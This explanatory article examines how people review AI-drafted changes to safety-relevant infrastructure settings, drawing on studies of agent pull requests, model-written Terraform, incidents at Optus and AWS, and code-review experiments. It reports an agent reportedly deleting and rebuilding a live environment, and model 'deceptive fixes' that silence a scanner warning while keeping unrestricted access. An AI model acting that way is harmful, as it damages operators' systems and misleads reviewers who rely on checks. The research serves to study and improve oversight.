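# How people review AI-proposed changes to safety-relevant system configurations

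## What makes a configuration change safety-relevant, and why can its errors stay silent?

A computer system's configuration is the set of values, separate from its program code, that control how it behaves. A backup program's configuration, for example, sets how often it runs, how long it keeps copies, and whether it alerts someone when it fails. Engineers have long changed such settings by hand. AI systems now draft changes too, and a person often has to approve them before they take effect. That approval matters most for settings that protect against harm, because an error in one of them may cause no trouble on the day someone applies it.

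Large organisations keep much of their configuration as infrastructure code. These text files describe servers, networks and permissions, and a tool reads them and puts them into effect. Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* how this works in Terraform, a leading tool. An engineer declares each resource, such as a server or a firewall rule, in a block of text that contains its settings. Terraform converts the blocks into requests to a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, which creates or alters the actual resources. In one of their examples, a firewall rule admits incoming traffic from any address on the internet. The rule is valid, and the only sign of danger is a row of zeros where a careful reader would expect a narrower range of addresses.

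### Settings that guard against harm

A setting is safety-relevant if its function is to prevent harm, limit it, detect it or help people recover from it. The size of the change and the file it is in don't matter. Access permissions prevent harm when they stop most employees from deleting patient records. Encrypting stored data limits what a thief can do with a stolen disk. Alarm thresholds and logs help people detect harm, and backups and their retention periods help them recover from it. In a telephone network, routing settings determine which path an emergency call takes when a piece of equipment is out of service. In a company that runs AI systems, configuration settings determine which commands an AI may run without asking, how long the company keeps records of what the AI did, and how suspicious an action must look before a monitor alerts a person.

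Most ordinary settings are in constant use, so people notice quickly when one is wrong. A website with the wrong database address goes down within seconds, and somebody fixes it. Protective settings often sit idle, sometimes for years, so their errors can go unnoticed. When Verdet and colleagues scanned 812 open-source projects for recommended security settings, they found that access rules were the most widely adopted and encryption of stored data the most neglected. Encryption may be neglected partly because unencrypted storage works just as well until someone steals the data.

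### One change, from request to application

Suppose a small company backs up its customer database once a night. An alarm counts the failed backups in the past 24 hours and pages the on-call engineer if the count is above 0. Lately it has gone off on nights when the backup was fine. An engineer files a request to stop the false pages and hands it to an agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself to complete a task.

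The agent searches the company's files, finds the alarm and drafts an edit. Depending on how the company has set it up, the agent may first have to show an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse its next action. It then submits the edit as a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the shared files. The reviewer sees a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds, removes or alters. Here it comes to one altered line, with the old version above the new one:

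```diff
- page on-call if failed_backups_last_24h > 0
+ page on-call if failed_backups_last_24h > 10
```

Automated tests run at about the same time. They check that the file is well formed, that the threshold is a number and that the alarm still has someone to page. All the tests pass, the reviewer approves, and the company merges the change into the shared files. Terraform then compares those files with the running system and prints its plan output, a forecast of what the change will create, alter or destroy. Here, the plan output lists one alarm to alter and nothing to create or destroy. Someone may have to confirm this forecast before Terraform applies the change. Many teams instead produce the plan output before the merge, so that the reviewer can read it next to the diff. Some add a second approver, a change board or a staged rollout, in which the change reaches a small part of the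 system first.

So a person might have to approve the agent's edit, the pull request and the plan output, but none of these checks is guaranteed to exist. If the agent has credentials to change the alarm directly, there may be no pull request, and then the approval prompt is the only review.

The edit has disabled the alarm. Only one backup runs each night, so the number of failures in 24 hours is either 0 or 1 and can never exceed 10. Any threshold of 1 or more would have disabled the alarm too. A threshold of 10 might be sensible in a company that runs hundreds of backups a night. To see that it is wrong here, the reviewer has to know how often the backup runs, which the diff doesn't show. That information is in the schedule, probably in another file.

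The false pages stop, as the engineer asked, so the change looks like a success. An alarm that cannot fire is as silent as one with nothing to report. When the backup starts failing every night some months later, no one is alerted. The company finds out when it loses the database and tries to restore it.

### Latent errors

The wrong threshold is a latent error, a wrong setting that causes no visible failure until someone needs the function it governs. The most direct attempt to count such errors is *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016). It examined six widely used programs: HDFS, YARN and HBase, which store and process data across many machines; the web server Apache; the web proxy Squid; and the database MySQL. The researchers picked out 182 settings that govern reliability and recovery, such as those for error handling, backup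 and switching to a standby machine. They read the source code to see whether each program checked or used the values at startup. If an error could go undetected at startup, they planted one, launched the program and triggered the emergency the setting was meant to handle. For example, they killed HDFS's main server to see whether the standby took over.

| Program | Settings studied | No dedicated check at start-up | Open to latent errors |
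|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 44 | 41 | 17 (38.6%) |
| YARN | 35 | 29 | 9 (25.7%) |
| HBase | 25 | 18 | 3 (12.0%) |
| Apache | 14 | 4 | 3 (21.4%) |
| Squid | 21 | 9 | 3 (14.3%) |
| MySQL | 43 | 6 | 2 (4.7%) |

About a fifth of the settings, 37 of 182, were open to latent errors. The last two columns differ because many programs use a setting at start-up even when they never formally check it, so a bad value causes an immediate failure. The dangerous settings are those a program neither checks nor uses until late. In HDFS, a typing mistake in one timeout could go unread until the main server failed. The switch to the standby then failed too, and the whole storage service became unavailable. In Squid, a wrong file path in a setting used only for log rotation surfaced after days of normal running. It caused more than seven hours of downtime and took 48 hours to diagnose.

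The severity figures come from a major US storage company that Xu and colleagues had to keep anonymous. Latent errors made up 47.6% of its customers' configuration issues but 75% of the high-severity ones, and on average they took about 30% longer to diagnose than other configuration errors. These figures cover one company's cases from before 2016, so the 75% may not hold elsewhere. The finding that latent errors tend to be more severe is easier to trust, because idle settings are often those for backup and recovery, where an error makes an existing emergency worse.

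Their remedy was a tool called PCHECK, which finds the instructions in a program that would eventually use a setting and copies them into a small checking routine. It removes anything that could disturb the running system, then runs the routine at start-up. If the routine produces an error, PCHECK reports it to the administrator immediately. PCHECK caught just over three quarters of the 58 real latent errors it was tested on.

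PCHECK would very probably miss the error in the backup alarm. It looks for signs such as crashes and error codes, and comparing a count of failures with 10 produces none of these. The number is valid but wrong for the backup schedule and for what the company wanted the alarm to do. Hu, Huang and Huang (2020), in *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems*, use the word "specious" for settings that are valid and still do damage in production. They were concerned with slow performance rather than disabled safeguards, but both kinds of error are hard for a checking tool to find for a similar reason, which is that no value is malformed.

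A good human reviewer may fill this gap, but even obvious errors seem to get through. Xu and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which 42% of the configuration errors behind high-impact incidents were "obvious" ones such as typos. They take this as a sign of the limits of code review and testing. The figure covers only errors that got through, so it doesn't show how often reviewers miss them.

Newer counts of configuration errors do not show how many are latent. Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, collected 2,662 posts from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow about security misconfigurations in Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. The most common subject was access and privileges, at 23.8% of the errors. They also ran scanners, programs that check configuration files against lists of known bad patterns, on early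 and stable versions of 73 projects. Critical security errors often persisted into the stable version or came back. One error they describe is plainly latent. An application without a "liveness probe", the setting that lets Kubernetes detect and restart a frozen application, runs normally until it freezes. But they did not count latent errors separately, and forum posts would be a poor source for such a count because people mostly post about problems they have noticed.

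### The Optus emergency-call failure

On 18 September 2025, a routine change to the network of the Australian telecommunications company Optus blocked most calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. People wrote the change request, chose the procedure, reviewed it and carried it out, all without AI. The Optus board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, which came out that December. TelSoc's *News and Events* carried a detailed summary of the review by the trade newsletter CommsDay.

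Optus and its contractor Nokia were upgrading a series of firewalls. They had done six earlier upgrades of the same type without taking equipment out of service. This time an Optus engineer had doubts and decided to isolate the firewall first, "to err on the side of caution". Isolation is safe only if engineers divert the traffic beforehand, and Optus's change request to Nokia did not clearly call for that. Nokia then picked a written procedure from 2022 that lacked an automatic diversion step, although its staff had used a newer one at the same exchange weeks earlier. The procedure passed three peer reviews. Nokia also rated the change as urgent and as having "no impact", so the change bypassed a deeper engineering review. Shortly after midnight, Nokia locked the gateway while emergency calls still depended on it.

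Schott attributed the failure to carelessness and not following the correct process. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's critique, objects that whoever did the work that night followed the selected and peer-reviewed procedure exactly. The objection looks right about the night's work. The mistake was in the choice of procedure, and the people best placed to catch it were the three reviewers, who had to notice that a step was missing. Why they missed it is the most important thing we don't know, and the critique faults the lack of curiosity about it in Schott's review.

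Two days after the outage, Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said that the company's monitoring had shown nothing abnormal after the change and that Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. In Schott's more critical account, ordinary calls did find other routes within moments, and Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failures. But an alert had fired within minutes of the start of work, and Nokia attributed it to the planned change. When a second alert followed about half an hour later, Optus asked whether it was related to the firewall work, but nobody investigated further. The engineers also missed a rise in call failures in the checks meant to confirm that the change had succeeded. Five customers told Optus by phone that they could not reach Triple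 Zero, but the call centre did not escalate their reports. Optus tested the emergency line only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. Nokia restored the gateway shortly after 2:20 pm, around 14 hours after locking it.

By then people had made 605 attempts to call Triple Zero, of which 150 connected. The review linked two deaths to the failed calls, according to Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025); early reports had linked four deaths to the outage. In July 2026 Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court, alleging that the company breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions during the outage (ACMA, 2026).

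A much older change probably made the night worse, and it resembles the backup alarm more closely than the firewall work does. A phone that cannot reach its own network is supposed to place emergency calls through a rival's, and a timer sets how long it keeps trying before it looks for an alternative. Optus had cut this timer from 600 seconds to 10 because the regulator was worried that some Google phones could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. Other Australian carriers used 150 to 600 seconds. According to TelSoc, the short setting appears to have made phones less likely to switch networks, and only 66 of the 605 attempts got through on a rival network. Optus had changed a protective setting to make emergency calls more reliable, and the drawback stayed hidden until a gateway went out of service. Optus has since put the timer back to 600 seconds.

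Rue later told a Senate inquiry that Optus now also confirms that emergency routing works before and after every network change, monitors Triple Zero calls state by state, and places test calls every day in each state and territory (Davis, 2025, *Optus update*). A test call tries out the protective function before anyone's life depends on it. The equivalent for the backup alarm would be to make one backup fail on purpose and see whether the engineer's phone rings.

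## What do AI systems get wrong when they change configurations?

The edit that disabled the backup alarm was a made-up example. Researchers have studied what goes wrong in real edits by reviewing the changes that agents submit to software projects, and by giving models configuration tasks and scanning the results. A few failures have also become public.

### What agents submit to real projects

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code. People, bots and agents opened them in 49,241 public GitHub repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. More than four in five of the pull requests involved Terraform.

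The researchers first sorted the pull requests by who had written them. They counted an agent as disclosed if its own account had opened the pull request or the pull request carried its signature. They counted it as undisclosed if the pull request came from a developer's account but one of the commits contained a trace of the agent, such as the line "Generated with Claude Code". A third group came from automation bots, simpler programs that mostly propose newer versions of software packages. The researchers classified everything else as human. That group probably contains some AI work too, since an engineer who copies a setting out of a chat window leaves no trace. Any such mixing would make people and agents look more alike than they are.

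Before May 2025, agents opened fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month. In May 2026 they opened 8,057, more than a fifth of that month's total, and most came from undisclosed agents.

| | People | Undisclosed agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 199,343 | 27,842 | 10,779 |
| Median lines changed | 71 | 302 | 247 |
| Merged overall | 78.9% | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Merge rate compared with people's in the same repository | – | 4.0 points lower | 10.4 points lower |
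| Widened permissions (estimate) | 9.8% | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Might destroy stored data (tentative estimate) | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

The clearest difference is size. The median pull request from an undisclosed agent changed 302 lines across 8 files, compared with 71 lines across 4 files for the median one from a person. The groups overlap a good deal, but a reviewer of agents' work typically has about four times as much to read. In the backup example, the reviewer had to connect one altered line with a schedule in another file, which would probably be harder if the line were one of 302.

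Merge rates are harder to interpret because undisclosed agents tend to work in repositories where maintainers, who decide what enters a project, merge most pull requests. Maintainers merged 87.4% of undisclosed agents' pull requests and 78.9% of people's. In the repositories where undisclosed agents tend to work, however, they also merged 86.2% of people's pull requests, against 75.6% elsewhere. Barrak and colleagues then compared agents with people in the same repository, adjusting for the size of the change, the tool and the month. In that comparison, undisclosed agents' merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower than people's, and the gap for disclosed agents grew from 2.6 points to 10.4. In a second sample, which left out demonstration projects and limited how much any one repository could contribute, the gaps shrank to 2.1 points for undisclosed agents and 8.4 for disclosed ones. Adjusting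 for the type of change made no further difference.

Merge rates don't measure the quality of changes, because a reviewer can accept a change without reading it or noticing a latent error. A refused change isn't necessarily bad either. The researchers read 60 refused agent pull requests by hand and found that 16 had never been meant to merge. They could find no reason for the closure of 27, and only 4 closures explicitly concerned the use of an agent.

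Who submits a change also seems to affect whether maintainers accept it. They merged 86.6% of the pull requests containing work by GitHub's agent Copilot when a developer submitted them, and 70.3% when Copilot did. Developers may discard the worst drafts before submitting them, but the study could not distinguish this from other explanations, such as closer scrutiny of work visibly submitted by an agent.

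*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests by AI agents across software in general, not only infrastructure code, and confirmed 1,293 as security-related. Most of these did supporting work, such as tests, documentation, configuration and error handling, rather than repairing a specific vulnerability. Maintainers merged the security-related pull requests less often than agents' other ones and took longer to handle them. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as a sign of heightened scrutiny, which is plausible, though the longer times could also include days when nobody had opened the pull request. They also found that rejection was more strongly associated with complexity and wordiness than with security topics.

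### Permissions, stored data and waste

For safety, a change's effect on permissions matters more than whether somebody merged it. Barrak and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, label each change without telling it who had written the change. One label marked changes that gave a person or program more effective access than before. After correcting for the model's labelling errors, they estimated that 14.2% of undisclosed agents' pull requests widened permissions, compared with 9.8% of people's.

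The researchers could not establish that gap statistically, though it would be worrying if it were real. Their correction relied on a human audit of 240 pull requests, which is small for this purpose. They accepted a difference only if two ways of calculating the margin of error both ruled out zero, and this one did not meet that standard. They established no difference between people and undisclosed agents in the kinds of change each made. Disclosed agents, however, created new infrastructure more often than people (34.0% of pull requests against 21.4%) and extended existing infrastructure less often (7.5% against 20.2%), and both differences met the standard.

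Widening a permission can also be correct, as when a new service needs access to its database. The 14.2% figure is therefore a rough guide to how often a reviewer has to ask whether new access is broader than necessary. Maintainers merged permission-widening changes from undisclosed agents almost as often as those from people in the same repository. The agents' merge rate was an estimated 1.6 percentage points lower, with a margin of error that included zero. A merge doesn't show whether the maintainer checked the new access carefully or didn't notice it.

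By contrast, the estimate for destroying stored data is 8.5% for people and well below that for agents. The label covers changes that delete a resource holding data, such as a database, or force Terraform to replace it. Terraform cannot change some settings on a running resource, so it deletes the resource and builds a new one. A one-line edit can therefore empty a database if the reviewer overlooks the word "replace" in the plan output. The researchers tested the labelling on a sample with only three true cases and treat the result as tentative, so it would be rash to conclude that agents are more careful than people here.

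They had a firmer result on waste. They paired each agent's Terraform pull request with the nearest one in time by a person in the same repository, usually within days, and looked for six wasteful patterns, such as oversized machines or too many resources in a single file. In the 2,645 pairs where both changes concerned Amazon's cloud, 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the people's introduced at least one pattern. The data are compatible with the odds being anywhere from 17% lower to 25% higher for agents than for people. For disclosed agents alone, the rates were 15.1% for agents and 13.1% for people, but there were too few pairs to conclude much.

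Most of the cases were changes that left the project without a shared place to keep Terraform's state, its record of the resources it manages. This happened in 7.7% of agents' changes and 7.6% of people's. Both members of a pair introduced a wasteful pattern in 95 pairs, compared with about 28 expected by chance, so the project's habits and the task seem to matter more than who writes the change. About two in five changes that created new infrastructure introduced a wasteful pattern, whether an agent or a person wrote them.

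This near-tie is more reassuring about cost than about safety. One of the six patterns is keeping logs for a long time or forever. The detector would flag a log that a company keeps for a year because a regulation requires it, and the researchers did find such cases. It would not flag a log that the company deletes after a day, which could leave investigators with nothing to examine after a break-in.

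### Which changes call for a closer look

Barrak and colleagues also sorted the types of change by how much review they might need. They suggested delegating a type to agents if maintainers accepted undisclosed agents' work about as often as people's and few of the agents' changes showed signs of risk. They suggested targeted review if at least 15% of agents' changes widened permissions or might destroy stored data, or if at least 5% introduced a wasteful pattern. The results for the main types follow.

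| Type of change | Agents' changes that widened permissions | Agents' changes that might destroy stored data | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify existing settings | 10.4% | 7.5% | Delegate |
| Fix something broken | 11.9% | 4.2% | Delegate |
| Create new infrastructure | 10.5% | 2.5% | Targeted review |
| Extend existing infrastructure | 24.1% | 5.6% | Targeted review |
| Migrate to another platform or tool | 12.3% | 25.3% | Targeted review |
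| Reorganise files | 2.0% | 15.2% | Targeted review |
| Remove resources | 1.7% | 27.9% | Targeted review |
| Upgrade versions | 1.1% | 3.4% | More evidence needed |

Upgrades are in the last group because maintainers merged undisclosed agents' upgrades 11.6 percentage points less often than people's. That gap may mean little, because when the researchers read ten of the unmerged upgrades, they found that automatic clean-up had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three.

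The grouping is a sensible first attempt to decide where reviewers should spend their time. A quarter of agents' extensions expanded access, and about as many migrations and removals might have destroyed data. But the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results, call them exploratory, and don't apply the grouping to disclosed agents.

The first row has a bigger problem. Raising the backup alarm's threshold from 0 to 10 modifies an existing setting, which is the type of change Barrak and colleagues consider promising to delegate. Acceptance by maintainers cannot reveal this kind of error, because the error gets through when the maintainer sees nothing wrong. The signs of risk that Barrak and colleagues looked for don't include a disabled alarm either. A team with many protective settings would probably do better to sort changes by what the setting guards against than by whether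 the change creates or modifies a setting.

### Valid files with insecure settings

A more direct way to study security is to scan the code that models write. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released between July 2024 and December 2025. Each model was given 458 written requests for pieces of cloud infrastructure and wrote new files rather than changing existing ones. If a validation program rejected a file, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to five attempts. The researchers then scanned the files with Checkov, which checks infrastructure code against a long list of security rules.

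With enough retries, some recent models produced valid files for 80 to 90% of even the more complex requests. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded how well each file matched the request and gave top marks to most files from the newest OpenAI models tested. Yet Checkov typically found five to fifteen violations of its rules in each file.

About 70% of those breaches were of low or informational severity, and none were critical. Checkov's standard rules include one on whether a database keeps its backups long enough and another on whether a company encrypts its database's performance statistics with its own key. Most people would worry much more about the first. Even so, GPT-5.1-codex-mini, one of the newer models, had 253 high-severity breaches across the 458 requests, or roughly one for every two files. Newer models did not have fewer breaches than older ones, partly because they tended to put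 more resources in each file. Hase and colleagues did not compare the models with engineers, so they could not show whether people would have done better.

The retries may explain part of the result. The models got feedback on mistakes that made a file invalid and corrected most of them, but they got none on insecure values because Checkov checked for those only at the end. A company's agent can easily be in the same position if automated tests catch a badly formed file but not an alarm that cannot fire.

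### A warning disappears and the danger stays

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested what happens when a model also sees a scanner's warnings. It used 28 Terraform files, each with one planted security defect, and 68 files from real projects. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each file, a model received the full text, one warning from the Checkov scanner, and an instruction to make the smallest change that addressed the warning and to leave unrelated resources alone. It had one attempt and was not told what danger the rule behind the warning was meant to prevent.

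The researchers put every repair through five checks. For Gemini, the model they examined in most detail, the results were these.

| Check | Condition for passing | Repairs that passed, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted warning | The one warning has gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| Full scan | The whole file is free of warnings | 10 (10.4%) |
| Validation | Terraform accepts the file's structure | 87 (90.6%) |
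| Plan | Terraform can produce a plan output | 38 (39.6%) |
| Plan comparison | The plan outputs from before and after the repair can be compared | 37 (38.5%) |

The checks are separate, so a repair could fail the full scan and still pass validation. The other two models had similar results, with 8.3% of GPT-4o's repairs and 12.5% of Claude's passing the full scan.

Alsaid and colleagues emphasize that the success rate fell from 83.3% when a fix only had to remove the target warning to 10.4% when the whole file had to be clean. A team that checks only the target warning could therefore overestimate how many of its files are clean. But the drop is an unfair measure of the models' mistakes, because they were told to fix one warning and leave the rest alone. If a file began with two warnings, a model that followed this instruction exactly would fail the full scan. The files with planted defects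 provide better evidence of collateral damage. Gemini properly repaired all 23 of those that reached plan comparison, but 10 of the 23 repairs introduced at least one new warning.

#### The permission that survived its repair

Some repairs removed the warning but not the danger. Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes". The term describes the result, and they had no evidence that any model intended to evade a rule.

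One of their examples concerns access to Amazon's storage service. An Amazon access policy consists of statements, each of which lists some actions and the resources on which the holder may perform them. An asterisk stands for everything. The original policy contained a statement that allowed every storage action on every resource, and according to the researchers it triggered a Checkov rule against unrestricted permissions. The model split the statement in two. In simplified form, the change looked like this:

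```diff
- allow every storage action on *
+ allow some storage actions on one named resource
+ secondary block: allow every storage action on *
```

Whoever holds this policy can still do anything to any of the company's stored files. The first new statement looks like an improvement because it names a particular resource, but permissions of this kind add up, so a narrow grant does not limit the broad one beside it. According to the researchers, the scanner stopped flagging the policy because the asterisk had moved to a place the rule did not check. The file was valid and Terraform could plan it.

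A reviewer who sees only this diff has some reason to feel reassured, because the request was to fix a permission warning, the new policy is longer and more specific, and the warning is gone. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to look past how the policy is arranged and work out what it lets its holder do. The researchers rated nine of their ten cases as hard to detect for this reason. A simple program could do better, because it only has to look for statements that still apply to every resource. The researchers wrote such a filter for Terraform's plan data, and it caught all nine, but they tested it on the cases that had inspired it.

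#### How common are such repairs?

The paper's headline figure, that 71.4% of the real-world repairs were deceptive, deserves little weight because the sample is small. Only 14 of Gemini's 68 real-world repairs reached plan comparison, and 10 of those were deceptive, which gives a margin of error from 45% to 88%. The deceptive count was 9 out of 14 for GPT-4o and 8 out of 14 for Claude. Most of the other files did not reach plan comparison because Terraform could not load everything it needed in the test environment, which has nothing to do with the quality of the repair.

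When the researchers added scaffolding so that more files could be planned, they could judge 31 more of Gemini's repairs. None was deceptive, 28 were sound, and 3 left the original warning in place. Pooling the two sets lowers the rate of deceptive repairs to 10 out of 45, or 22%. Even this estimate may be less precise than it appears, since nine of the ten deceptive repairs came from a single Checkov rule.

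Alsaid and colleagues identify that rule as CKV2_AWS_11, which does not match their description of it. They describe a check for permissions that apply to every resource, but Checkov lists its rules on unrestricted permissions as CKV_AWS_355 and CKV_AWS_356. On Checkov's list, CKV2_AWS_11 checks whether a company records the traffic on its private cloud network. The rule with the matching number in Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* is also about traffic records. The paper does not explain the mismatch.

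This could be a numbering error, which would change little. But if the models were warned about missing traffic records, the unrestricted permission was a separate problem that nobody had asked them to fix, and "deceptive" would be the wrong word for leaving it there. Until someone resolves this, the example is best read as an illustration of how a repair can pass a scanner's check and leave the danger in place. That can happen whether or not the paper's count is right, because any scanner that matches patterns can miss the same danger in another form.

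The three models are also a reason for caution, because they date from 2024 or 2025 and companies now use much more capable agents, which can usually run a scanner themselves and try again. Barrak and colleagues collected pull requests dating up to May 2026, which show more recent agents at work, but they did not check whether each setting did its job. Better models will probably make fewer plain mistakes. It is less clear that they will do better when the request leaves out the setting's purpose, since a model cannot deduce from an alarm's threshold alone how often the company runs its backups.

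### The Kiro disruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down in one region for about 13 hours. The region was in mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. Two months later, the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and Amazon has not published its internal report on the cause.

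In that account, engineers gave Kiro an issue to resolve and let it work "without intervention". The agent chose to "delete and re-create the environment", as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. If this is right, nobody reviewed the step that did the damage. Deleting and rebuilding is a good way to repair a test system, but on a live system customers lose the service until the rebuilding is finished.

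Amazon disputed the story in a public rebuttal that GeekWire called unusual. It attributed the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company argued that a role, meaning a named set of permissions, had the wrong settings, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second such event at AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise.

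Both accounts may be true. The agent may have chosen a destructive way to solve the problem, and it could act on that choice only because someone had given it, or the engineer using it, too much access. A person with the same role could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but an engineer might well have hesitated before deleting a live environment. Access that is safe enough for a cautious engineer may therefore not be safe for an agent that acts quickly and alone.

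Amazon's version also makes the incident a better example of a latent error. A role with too many permissions causes no trouble while everyone who holds it behaves sensibly. This role did no visible harm until something used the extra permissions and caused the disruption. Whoever approved the role, if anyone did, had the earliest chance to prevent that.

Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption, so its own staff or monitoring presumably noticed it. Afterwards the company introduced what it described as numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. It did not say whether a colleague must now see each command or only approve the access. The difference matters because an agent can take many steps once it has access.

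### The reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the press reported a new rule requiring engineers working with AI tools to get additional approval. Amazon called these reports false. The dispute concerned the retail site, and Amazon did not withdraw its earlier statement confirming that AWS requires peer review for access to live systems.

The same statement describes a small case that may be more typical of everyday work than the Kiro disruption. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said this was the only one of the recent outages that involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. It said the real cause was that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have, and that it has fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

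In this case, an engineer saw the AI's suggestion before anything happened and acted on it. The advice presumably looked reasonable, and it was based on a wiki page that had once been correct. To catch the error, the engineer would have had to know that the page was out of date. As with the backup alarm, the text under review didn't contain the fact the reviewer needed.

### Failures that nobody reports

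These incidents became public because something stopped working. Journalists heard about an outage, the company responded, and an incident database recorded it. An AI-drafted change that switched off an alarm or left a permission too broad could go unnoticed for years. If it eventually caused harm, investigators might trace the harm to the setting without learning that an AI had drafted the change, especially since most of the agents that Barrak and colleagues detected had worked under a developer's name. Public incidents therefore almost certainly undercount silent failures, and nobody can tell from them by how much.

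Such errors may have many chances to reach live systems. In a survey commissioned by Spacelift, a third of infrastructure teams said they would apply AI-written Terraform code to live systems without any review, and another 43% said they review it only minimally. Spacelift sells tools for managing infrastructure code, so it has an interest in the result.

Silent errors are found only when someone looks for them. Researchers could stage emergencies like those of Xu and colleagues to test changes that agents have drafted and people have approved, and count how many protective settings still work after the merge.

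## How many errors do people catch when they review a change?

Researchers can't tell from approved changes how many errors reviewers missed, because a missed error looks just like a correct setting until it does harm. Instead, they plant a known error in a change, give the change to reviewers without saying where the error is, and measure the detection rate, which is the share of reviewers who report the error.

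A high detection rate can be worthless by itself. Suppose a team receives 100 changes, 5 of them harmful. A reviewer who rejects all 100 has a detection rate of 100% but also blocks the 95 sound changes. A good test therefore includes sound changes and measures both false alarms (sound changes that a reviewer flags as faulty) and review time. A reviewer who catches four of the five harmful changes by spending two hours on each change would need five working weeks to review all 100.

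Counting false alarms also helps to distinguish skilled reviewers from those who simply report more problems. In one test, 30 paid developers searched a small web application that had seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers who find more errors may therefore do so partly because they are more willing to report problems.

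Experiments can overstate or understate how many errors people catch at work. Participants know they are being studied, so they probably look harder than usual, and they encounter errors far more often than they would at work. But they are also reading unfamiliar material with no colleague to ask.

### Two flaws with the same cause

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review a code change online. The change was about 140 lines of Java code and added a feature for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not tell participants at first that they were interested in security.

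Every version of the change had a security flaw because the program accepted a value from a user without checking it. In one version, the value went straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in a command of their own. This is SQL injection, a textbook example. In the other version, the program didn't check that a quantity was within limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

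Of the 80 reviewers given code with the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Of the 66 given code with the unchecked quantity, only 14 found it (21%, though the paper reports 18%). The same kind of check would have fixed either flaw, so reviewers probably caught the SQL injection more often because it looked more familiar. One participant called it "literally school example". Few reviewers seem to have asked what the program would do with an unusual quantity.

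The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked quantity, but 60 people, or 41% of the total, still missed the vulnerability. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which about half of all participants found. Eight people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken that bug for the vulnerability.

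The backup alarm's new threshold is more like the unchecked quantity than the SQL injection. The number 10 doesn't look like a well-known mistake, so the reviewer has to work out its effect.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Many participants said afterwards that they had read the code for style or correctness and hadn't thought about security. If so, asking reviewers to consider security might help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Less is More* with 150 participants and a 160-line code change that let users register for a web service.

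This change had two flaws. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The MD5 flaw is about as close to a configuration error as these experiments come, because it is a single named value, set to "MD5", that is valid and causes no trouble unless someone steals the stored passwords.

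The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups.

| Instructions to the reviewer | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

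(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

The request took little effort and made a large difference. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received it, with or without a checklist, as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Counting both flaws together, reviewers who didn't receive the request found 12% of the flaws they could have found, and those who received the request but no checklist found 54%.

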